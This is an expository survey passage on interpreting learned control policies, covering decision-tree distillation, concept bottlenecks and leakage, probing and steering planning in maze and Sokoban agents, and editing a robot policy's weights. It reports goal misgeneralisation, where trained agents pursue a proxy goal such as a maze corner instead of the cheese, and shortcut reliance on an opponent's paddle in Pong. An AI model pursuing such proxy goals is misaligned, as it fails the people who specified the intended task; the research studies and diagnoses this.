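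### Whether a person can follow 411 nodes

A tree of 411 nodes has 205 tests and 206 leaves. Its depth is 16, so each command takes at most 16 comparisons, and an investigator with a printout and the recorded features could check a command in a few minutes. Understanding the whole policy is far harder, because a certifier would have to read 206 paths averaging at least seven tests each. Most of those tests concern individual cells of the lidar grid, so the certifier would also have to work out which groups of cells represent a doorway or a person.

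*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) uses "simulatability" to mean whether people can calculate a model's output by hand in a reasonable time. Kohler and colleagues argue that VIPER's deep trees fail this test. They consider these trees explainable, because software can always list the rules behind an action, but not interpretable, because people can't do the calculation themselves. This criticism is fair for the larger trees, such as a 9,757-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a simulated running robot, but it seems too harsh for a single command from the 411-node tree.

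Summaries of a large tree have the same weaknesses as feature rankings. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 tests and trees of depth 20 with about 4,200. It reports which features are tested most often, with the distance to the nearest target first at 18% of the tests, and calls this an audit trail. But a feature tested only once, at the top of the tree, affects every decision, while one tested hundreds of times near the bottom may rarely matter.

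Researchers can test directly whether people can follow a tree by giving them the tree and a situation and asking for the action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this for balancing a pole on a cart, and *ReShap* did it for Ms. Pac-Man with 50 people. In a study with 231 participants, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that people who saw a tree predicted the agent's actions better than people who read a text description. Participants nevertheless rated one of the text versions as more useful than the tree. People with more computer science experience were more favourable to trees, so an engineer and a bystander may need different presentations of the same policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025)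 has a language model write an explanation from a distilled tree.

### Shorter trees and programs

Extracted trees are large partly because they are trained to imitate another policy. Vos and Verwer show this in a 12 by 12 grid where an agent on slippery ice has to avoid holes. They limited the trees to three levels of tests, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER's tree scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible one. It used some of its leaves for the right side of the grid, which the complex teacher often visits but an agent following the tree never reaches, so too few remained to steer the agent around the holes on the left.

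Vos and Verwer's own method, OMDT, searches for the tree of a given size with the highest return instead of imitating another policy. It scored 0.68 in the same grid. In 8 of 13 small problems, its seven-test trees came close to the best possible policy. For a robot in a three-dimensional grid, seven tests did as well as the 68 that another program needed to copy the best policy exactly. But OMDT needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. In noughts and crosses, which has only 2,424 states, it scored 0.43 after two hours, compared with VIPER's 0.80. A robot with 213 features has far too many possible states for this approach.

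Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, shortens trees by allowing tests that compare two features. If a robot should turn towards the side with more space, for example, one test on the difference between the left and right distances is enough. A tree that can only test one distance at a time needs a long series of thresholds to approximate the same rule, such as checking whether the left distance is above 1 m and, if so, whether the right one is too. INTERPRETER also limits the number of nodes and turns the tree into a short Python program. With 64 nodes and object coordinates as features, its programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. They did worse than the network in Tennis and failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

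People can spot bad reasons for decisions in a program this short and edit it to fix them. In Pong, the opponent's height on the screen is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's, and one of the program's six tests used the opponent. Kohler and colleagues changed that test to use the ball instead. The program played as well as before, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent earned nothing for bringing rescued divers to the surface and rarely did so. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when a diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

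Robots don't always need big trees. In MSVIPER, the tree edited for outdoor driving had only 17 nodes (eight tests and nine leaves), so a person could read it in full. MSVIPER reports that its outdoor trees performed much like the network. The indoor robot's tree needed many more nodes, probably because the robot had to avoid people and furniture, while the outdoor simulation had uneven ground but no obstacles.

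### Distilling a language model's decisions

The teacher can be a language model instead of a policy trained by reward. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, distilled the decisions of a language model that supervises a simulated warehouse robot. A conventional planner and controller drive the robot, but it gets stuck when something not on its map blocks the route. Every two seconds, the supervisor receives a report on the robot's situation and can tell it to plan a new route, wait, turn, rejoin its route, call a person or continue.

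The software uses the tree if it has a trusted rule for the situation. Otherwise, the software sends the report to the language model, GPT-6 Luna, and stores the answer as a new rule. A rule becomes trusted once the model has returned the same answer in two separate runs. The rules use 13 features, such as how long the robot has stood still and what is blocking it, with thresholds mostly taken from the model's written instructions. After 200 practice layouts and 73 to 81 calls to the model, the trees contained about 30 rules, few enough for a person to read.

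On 20 new layouts, the finished trees, running without the language model, handled 18, 19 and 18 correctly in three repeats. Success meant reaching the goal, or calling a person when there was no way through. The language model alone handled 16, 15 and 18, and hand-written rules handled 18. Part of the trees' advantage may be speed, since a tree runs in microseconds while the model takes about 1.5 seconds. The trees do better than the language model that taught them, so they are good replacements for it, but these results don't show that they explain its decisions.

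The experiment also tested whether the rules were useful. After each practice run, the software repeated the run in the simulator with one recovery replaced by "continue". At first, the tree learned from the model to wait whenever a moving pedestrian was ahead. A simple check of progress rated this rule good almost every time, because the robot moved on once the pedestrian had gone. The reruns showed that the robot would usually have arrived just as soon or sooner without waiting. In all three repeats of the experiment, the software withdrew the rule in the sixth practice run, after ten waits had proved unnecessary or harmful and none had been needed. "The robot stopped because a pedestrian was ahead" was still a faithful explanation of those stops, because the rule had caused them, even though waiting had not helped.

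Reruns did not remove every bad rule. Only 41% of the recoveries the method triggered in practice were needed, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules. When Ceder and colleagues repeated the same layouts several times, the language model sometimes put back a rule that the software had already removed from the tree. Reruns are also easier in a simulator, where pedestrians walk the same way each time. On a physical robot, the check would depend on how well a simulation could reproduce the people and obstacles the robot had encountered.

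## Policies built to decide through named concepts

A decision tree is only as readable as the features it tests, and single cells of a lidar grid mean little to a reader. A concept bottleneck avoids this by making the network estimate quantities that people have named, such as "door open", and choose its action from those estimates alone. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write such a policy as

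π(s) = f(g(s))

The first part, g, turns the state s, often an image, into a list of concept values. The second part, f, turns that list into an action. For the robot in front of the chair, the list might be "obstacle within 1 m ahead: yes", "more room on the left: yes" and "goal within 30 degrees: yes". Nothing else in the scan can affect the command. In the usual form of training, people supply the correct concept values for many states, and the network minimises

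L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL measures how badly the agent does its task, L_C measures the errors in the concepts, and λ sets the balance between them.

If the design holds, a list of the concept values covers everything the action depended on. It doesn't show how f combined them, because f is often a neural network too.

### From objects to relations to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the last part, which chooses the action, readable as well. Their agents, called SCoBots, play Atari games using three components. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, position, previous position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then calculate quantities such as the horizontal distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns by trial and error to choose actions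 from these quantities, and VIPER converts it into a decision tree that plays the game. In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree steers right because the left flag's signed horizontal distance from the skier is more than 15 pixels.

The relations matter more to the tree than to the network, which can compute a distance from two positions itself. Without the relations, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games, while the small networks got noticeably worse in only one.

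The trees scored about as well as networks trained on pixels in most of the nine games, for example 17.5 against 16.4 in Pong, but in Boxing they scored 69.0 against 90.3. The trees also had some advantages. Their object lists came from OCAtari, which reads positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, and in Skiing and Kangaroo the researchers gave them extra rewards that the pixel networks did not get. Without these rewards, the concept-based agents did as badly in Skiing as the pixel networks. Delfosse and colleagues also trained the small networks with 5% of objects missing and random position errors of about three pixels, and performance fell noticeably only in Kangaroo.

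### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBot agent won easily, but its tree showed that, in the situation Delfosse and colleagues examined, it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. When a random agent played for 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every ten frames, had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the steadier signal. The obstacle and the goal were linked in the same way in the invented robot's training runs.

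To check what the agents relied on, Delfosse and colleagues used two modified versions of the game. In the first, the opponent is invisible but still plays. The SCoBot agents and the pixel networks, all trained on the ordinary game, fell to the level of random play. In the second, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its position no longer follows the ball's. Kohler and colleagues' Pong program played worse in this version until they edited the program.

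Hiding the opponent's paddle shows that an agent needs it, but also produces a screen unlike any in training. Stopping the paddle keeps every object in view and breaks the correlation between the paddle's position and the ball's. A drop in performance when the paddle is stopped is therefore better evidence that the agent was relying on the paddle's position in place of the ball's.

Saliency maps had not revealed the problem with the pixel networks, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which a sensible player would watch. Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful. The maps correctly marked the opponent as important, but they could not show whether the network used its position to aim past it or to find the ball. The SCoBot tree did show this for its own decisions, but it was only a clue about the pixel networks, which are separate policies.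 The hidden-opponent test exposed the pixel networks' dependence on the opponent.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They won with steep shots that are hard to catch. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

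Removing a concept gives a firmer guarantee than a reward does, because the tree cannot test a quantity it never receives. But removal also rules out legitimate uses of the concept, such as aiming at the gap the opponent has left, and someone has to notice the problem first. Relying on the concept was a mistake even though its name and value were correct and the tree accurately showed its use.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

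OCAtari calculates positions with a fixed program, so each coordinate contains only a position. When a network learns to estimate the concepts instead, their values can carry information beyond the named concepts, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose g outputs the probability that an obstacle is within 1 m ahead. For a chair within that distance, it outputs 0.91 when there is more room on the left and 0.97 when there is more room on the right. Both values round to "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate. But f can learn to turn left at 0.91 and right at 0.97. The explanation "It turned left because there was an obstacle ahead" would then omit why it turned left rather than right.

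*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the extra information as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is its probability, y is the output to be predicted (the robot's turn), and H is the remaining uncertainty. If left and right turns are equally common whenever c is "yes", the uncertainty about the turn is 1 bit. Knowing whether ĉ is 0.91 or 0.97 determines the turn, so the uncertainty falls to 0 and the leakage is 1 bit.

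How much leaks depends partly on how the two parts learn. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three arrangements:

- In joint training, g and f learn together. Success at the task then directly favours a g that smuggles useful information into the concept values.
- In sequential training, g learns from the concept labels first and f then learns from g's estimates. The task no longer shapes g, but f can still exploit accidental differences such as 0.91 and 0.97.
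- In independent training, f learns from the true labels. It never encounters a 0.91 and cannot learn what it stands for.

Ye and colleagues train the two parts alternately and freeze g while f learns from reward, so their method has the same strengths and weaknesses as sequential training. Rounding every value to yes or no also closes this channel, but then f cannot distinguish a doubtful obstacle from a certain one.

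Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it with the concepts least related to the correct output. A simple classifier tries to predict that output from the concepts' true values and then from the network's estimates. If it predicts better from the estimates, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves. For a robot, a value labelled "floor is wet" should not predict left turns. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly, but they validated their measure mainly on synthetic data. Neither test would have detected the Pong shortcut, because both compare estimated concepts with the true ones, and the opponent's true position already predicts the ball's height.

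### A robot with a path around its concepts

A bottleneck also fails if information can reach the action without passing through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that designers build such bypasses anyway because a model can do much worse at its task when its final part is limited to the concepts.

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, describe a robot that learns one environment after another without forgetting the earlier ones. After training in four simulated environments with increasing numbers of obstacles, it succeeded in 89% to 100% of runs in each. An encoder compresses 90 lidar readings into a code z, and another layer calculates a "behaviour mode" m from z. The mode consists of a safety value and an efficiency value, which add up to 1 in the paper's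 examples. Qin and Zhao present the mode as an explanation of the robot's actions.

However, their equation for the action is

a = π(z, m, s_bot, s_a)

The last two terms contain information about the robot and its target. The action layer receives the encoded scan z as well as the mode m. Since m is calculated from z, it gives the action layer no information that z doesn't already contain. The robot could steer entirely by z, and the mode would then be reported without affecting the steering.

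The paper's encoder training formula and pseudocode include the same direct path, but its description of the network's architecture omits z from the action layer's inputs. If that description is correct, the mode is a real bottleneck but its name is misleading. The mode's two values add up to 1, so they amount to a single number, which would have to carry all the action layer's information about the obstacles, including which side they are on. There would then be leakage, because a safety value of 0.76 would encode far more than a degree of caution.

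### The evidence that the modes mean something

Qin and Zhao's main evidence is four moments from one simulated run. At the start, when the robot is far from its target, safety and efficiency are nearly balanced at 0.46 and 0.54. The mode shifts towards safety as the robot turns near obstacles, then towards efficiency when nothing is close. Just before arrival, with obstacles nearby again, safety rises to 0.76. Qin and Zhao compare each value with what a person would consider sensible, so this is evidence of plausibility.

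The paper also shows five weights on parts of the reward, such as the penalties for turning and for coming too close to an obstacle. A fixed set of rules calculates these weights from the mode, so they are not independent evidence of what the mode means. As the robot turned near obstacles, the weight on the turning penalty fell from 0.68 to 0.35. The weights influenced what the robot learned, but the lower penalty at that moment could not have caused the turn, because the action layer doesn't receive the weights.

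Qin and Zhao compared two versions of the robot in a narrow corridor. One imitated demonstrated actions throughout training, and its mode always favoured safety. The other imitated them strongly for only the first fifth of training, and its mode came to favour efficiency, which they consider right for a corridor. Both had similar success rates. The comparison shows that training affects the modes, but it doesn't establish whether they influence how the robot drives.

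On a real robot, the safety value was low in open space and rose near obstacles. This is evidence that the mode tracks the surroundings outside the simulator. It does not show that the mode influences the robot's actions, because a distance meter unconnected to the robot's controls would produce much the same graph.

One reason to expect the mode to influence the action is that training adjusts the mode layer only through that influence. Without it, the layer would have kept its initial weights. But the effect could be tiny, or could differ from what the name "safety" suggests.

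### Holding the scan fixed and changing the mode

An experimenter could test this by taking the moment when safety was 0.76 and efficiency 0.24 and swapping the two values, while keeping the code z and the other inputs fixed. If the names are right, the recalculated command should be faster or less cautious. The experimenter would repeat this for many recorded scans, then keep the mode fixed and substitute the code from another scan. If changing the mode altered the speed by 0.01 m/s and changing the code altered it by 0.15 m/s, the mode would explain very little.

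In training, each code always came with the same mode, so a full swap creates a combination the action layer has never received. It is safer to start with small changes to the mode. Complete simulated runs with the mode held at high safety, and then at high efficiency, would show whether the mode affects clearance, collisions and travel time.

A clear effect in the right direction would justify the mode's name, but the command could still depend mostly on z. Qin and Zhao could measure how much the robot needs this bypass by training the action layer without z and comparing the success rates.

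Ye and colleagues changed individual concepts in their policies. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a door, changing only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's next action. When they replaced concept values at random with a probability of 20%, the reward fell, and it recovered as they corrected more of the concepts. These results are easier to interpret because f receives only the concepts.

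### The cost of labels

A policy visits millions of states in training, and joint training needs concept labels for all of them. Ye and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed in three ways. They collected labels in several rounds, because a policy reaches new situations as it improves. They skipped many near-identical neighbouring frames, and they requested labels where several concept networks disagreed most. They also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as the labeller. The rewards below are percentages of the reward an agent earns when given the true concepts.

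| Task | Labels, joint training | Labels, *LICORICE* | Reward, correct labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 million | 500 | 100% | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles on a grid | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | nearly 100% | under 25% |

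The savings are large, but the "correct" labels came from the games' own software, which stands in for a person who makes few or no mistakes. A navigation simulator can supply the distance to a chair in the same way. Even people find it harder to label whether a pedestrian is about to step aside.

Newer models would probably label better than GPT-4o, but any labelling error can make a faithful explanation factually wrong. In DoorKey, the policy earned 83% of the maximum reward although 31% of its concept values were wrong. If it treats an open door as closed, the explanation "It went for the key because the door was closed" correctly gives the policy's reason, even though the door was open.

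Combining automatic and human labels may make concepts more accurate. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding human labels for as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than using a vision-language model alone. Its models classify inputs and do not control an agent.

### Concepts that nobody named

Accurate labels don't help if the list lacks a concept the robot needs. Suppose the list contains "obstacle ahead" but not "more room on the left". A chair with space on its left and a chair with space on its right then give f the same input, so f has to respond to both in the same way, although they require opposite turns.

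Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of confusion to choose concepts automatically. For every pair of states with the same concept values, they find the action whose value differs most between the two. The largest such difference over all pairs is ε, and it limits how much return the best concept policy can lose:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

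V* is the return of the best unrestricted policy, and V_c is the return of the best policy that uses the concepts. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ at 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000ε. An ε of 0.01 points therefore allows a loss of 200 points, which is ten times the lidar robot's reward for reaching its goal.

Policies scored lower with fewer concepts or less accurate concept estimates. In a pole-balancing task scored from 0 to 100, policies with two concepts scored at most 38. Concept estimates that were 85% accurate limited the score to 43, whereas three concepts estimated with 95% accuracy gave a score of 77. In a grid world similar to DoorKey, 95% accuracy gave a score of 93, but in Pong it was not enough for a near-optimal score.

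The method of Raman and colleagues can only choose concepts from a list that someone has already written. Delfosse and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own agents' lists of objects and relations do not describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead takes candidate concepts from patterns that an algorithm finds inside a trained network, and adds them where the bottleneck's answers differ from those of an unrestricted model. It has been tested on images and text. People still have to work out what each pattern means, as they do with concepts found in networks without a bottleneck.

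Automatic selection can also bring back a concept that people would reject. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle distinguishes situations that call for different moves almost as well as the ball does, so a method that selects concepts for their relevance to decisions is unlikely to exclude it.

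## Goals and plans found inside trained networks

Even ordinary networks, which have no layer of named concepts, may learn internal quantities that people can identify, such as the position of a target or the next few moves. Researchers search for these quantities in the trained network, then change them to see whether the behaviour changes too. This can help when it is unclear which goal a policy has learned.

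### A mouse trained with cheese in the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to steer a mouse through mazes and rewarded it for reaching cheese. The layout varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The agent could still navigate unfamiliar mazes but pursued the wrong goal, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

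Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path τ must satisfy, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path under a mixture of agents that each seek some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid where the researchers could calculate both, they found a 0.9999 probability that a policy that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck after they moved its starting point.

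The reward was correct, but in training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward. More varied training helps to separate the two goals. As the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent found randomly placed cheese more often, although it still relied on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that concentrate on regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. In grid worlds, these methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than random variation was.

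### Why one state cannot reveal the goal

In a training maze, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require the same moves. Suppose the agent, a mouse, goes up at a junction and a saliency map highlights the cheese. The agent may be heading for the cheese or using it to locate the corner. If the map doesn't highlight the cheese, the agent may be ignoring it, or the corner alone may be enough to determine this particular move. The two goals would lead to different moves only if the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, and an attribution for one state doesn't show what the agent would do then.

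Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to a coin that was always beside the end wall in training. The policy had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate of the return peaked just before the wall. That estimate was also high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and a gradient map of it highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. An explanation based on the critic would therefore have wrongly suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

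### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of these maze agents. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They collected 5,239 test mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. They could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the path distance between the cheese and the separating square, and the straight-line distance between the cheese and that square. The agent's destination therefore depends on the maze, so neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" is correct as a global explanation.

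About halfway through the network, 128 channels each contain a 16 by 16 grid of activations, the numbers the network computes for the current image. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels whose high values marked the cheese's position. To test whether these channels carry only that position, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. If they do, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference.

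In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the separating square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. A broader test on every open square of 30 mazes gave a weaker result. Values from mazes with randomly placed cheese shifted the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% for values from mazes with cheese in the same place. The channels evidently carry information besides the cheese's position, so their label is only partly right.

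The researchers then tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5 at a chosen place in one channel. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each attempt by the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves on the direct path to the target:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 2.6% of the time. The averages combine easy and difficult targets, and control was weaker for targets farther from the usual route to the top right. Real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

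Another edit used the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The edits would also work if the channels only encoded the cheese's position and later layers determined whether the agent went there. In several mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, which fits this more modest reading. The experiments show that the network uses the cheese's position and which channels carry part of that information, but not what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

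### Reading a plan with linear probes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban well had learned to plan, even though it had no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. The agent plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Its network has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

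They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. Each layer's memory has 32 activations for every square of the board. For each possible answer k, a probe multiplies these activations g by learned weights w and adds up the results:

l_k = w_k1 g₁ + w_k2 g₂ + … + w_k32 g₃₂

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers for each concept are up, down, left, right and never, and the probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. The correct answer depends on what happens later in the game, so they recorded 3,000 complete games to train the probes and 1,000 to test them.

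The probes did far better than similar probes given the visible board instead of the network's activations. They also have only 160 weights each, too few to work out a solution themselves. The network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to predict its own future moves.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in a game. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network runs. In one level, the first route for a box ran down a corridor to a nearby target. Pushing the box along it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. After further passes through the network, the arrows formed a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during a game, the arrows changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open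 a shortcut, the agent used it in only some levels.

Such examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them, so measurements over many games are stronger evidence. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, the probes' predictions became more accurate as the network kept running. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed to wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. A search that works backward from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

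### Changing the plan to see whether the agent uses it

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but later layers may not use it. A robot's network might contain enough information to identify a chair's colour, for example, even if the colour never affects a command. To find out whether the agent uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and watch what the agent does.

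Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights for one answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

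| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, so a few successful edits without this control would have proved little. The probe weights did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the information. Similar edits also got the agent through levels it never solved without waiting first, and simply disrupting the network would be unlikely to do that reliably.

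Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plans of another Sokoban network of the same type can be read without probes, because 59 of its 96 channels directly mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Erasing these channels' memory from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of cases. Editing the channels that mark the agent's own path did so in 53.2%, partly because these channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box.

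The researchers also traced how connections between channels extend a route one square at a time. If this account is right, stronger connections should sustain longer routes. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied these connections by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. This result is stronger support for the account than another match with recorded games would be, because it confirmed a prediction outside the training conditions.

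### What looking inside adds and what it costs

An attribution to input features can show that a box influenced the agent's next move. The plan shows where the agent will push that box and which route it has abandoned. Explaining a robot's whole detour requires this kind of information. It is unknown whether the lidar robot has anything like a plan. Its network keeps no memory between commands, so it would have to work out any plan again for each command.

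These methods require access to the weights and activations, and usually the ability to run an altered copy of the network, so an investigator who has only a log of sensor readings and commands cannot use them. The maze and Sokoban networks are small and operate on grids, where a location in the network can correspond neatly to a location in the world. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an agent of any type can learn to plan in any environment.

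People still choose the labels. Bush and colleagues decided which concepts to look for, Mini and colleagues selected channels by eye, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of their 96 channels. An action may also depend on quantities that have no label, which a concept bottleneck rules out.

### Speed and direction inside robot policies

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models. These robot policies are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared what individual neurons add to the network's computation with the words in its vocabulary. They then chose groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value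 while the robot worked.

In ten simulated tasks, activating the "fast" groups moved the robot's gripper 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" groups. The effect varied greatly between settings, and in at least one it was slightly negative. Comparing two meaningful groups is a useful control, because any disturbance might change how the arm moves. But the distance the gripper moves doesn't show whether the robot still did its task well.

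*RoboIRS* (2026) uses internal edits to restore a trained policy's performance when its task changes. It also describes studies that use sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation pattern with a small number of active features. These features can reconstruct their input accurately and still lack information the robot needs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five vision-language-action policies in which the features reconstructed averaged activations well, but averaging over input positions had destroyed information essential to the action.

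### A robot that dropped the cube

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) permanently changed the weights of π0.5, a robot policy with about 3.35 billion parameters that controlled a simulated arm. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the policy usually picked up the cube but let go of it before reaching the bowl.

To find the cause, Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 recorded moments at which the policy released the cube too early. They changed only the instruction, keeping the images, the robot's state and the policy's random noise fixed. The policy still released the cube in all 21 cases when they called it something else, but in only one to three when they moved "in the bowl" next to the mention of the cube. They concluded that the policy had connected the bowl with the banana only. With the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana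 in the bowl", the unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 trials, compared with 3 of 32 for the original wording.

They then edited the weights so that the original wording would have the internal effect of the clearer one. For each of 17 layers in the vision-language part, they calculated

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

K contains 72 typical internal inputs under the original wording, averaged over six of the recorded failures. V contains the changes that the clearer wording makes at the same positions. The formula gives a small weight change, ΔW, that maps each row of K approximately to the matching row of V. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps ΔW from becoming too large.

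On 128 new starting positions with the original instruction, the edit raised successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 trials and spoiling two. Rerunning π0.5 with unchanged weights reverses about a third of paired outcomes, but in both directions, so this noise is very unlikely to explain such a lopsided difference. An equally large edit in random directions left performance about the same, with 9 successes in 64 compared with 13 without it. The improvement is therefore a real effect of the edit, at least for this policy in this simulator.

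### Whether a successful repair confirms the diagnosis

The repair is weaker evidence than the replays for Abbas and Seraj's explanation that the policy connected the bowl with the wrong object. They made the repair by copying everything that the clearer wording changed at the chosen positions, so it would probably have worked whatever the reason for the wording's success. The replays are more specific because they changed individual parts of the instruction.

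Abbas and Seraj also gave seven failing tasks to separate copies of the language model Claude Opus, which had to diagnose and repair the failures without seeing the existing edit. The copy assigned to the cube and banana also traced the fault to the wording, but it repaired the policy with a very different edit, to the output layer. This edit keeps the gripper closed in states like those in which it had opened too early, and it raised successes from 11 to 27 out of 64. An edit like this can stop the cube from falling without correcting how the policy processes the instruction.

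The location of the best repair does not settle the question either. In one set of 64 trials, the unedited policy succeeded 5 times. The edit to the vision-language part raised this to 55, while a similar edit to the part that produces movements raised it to only 20. Abbas and Seraj take this as evidence that the repair should be made where the policy processes the instruction. But the edit to the movement part had to be about as large as the existing weights, and it often made the gripper close before the arm had reached anything. These side effects may partly explain its poor result.

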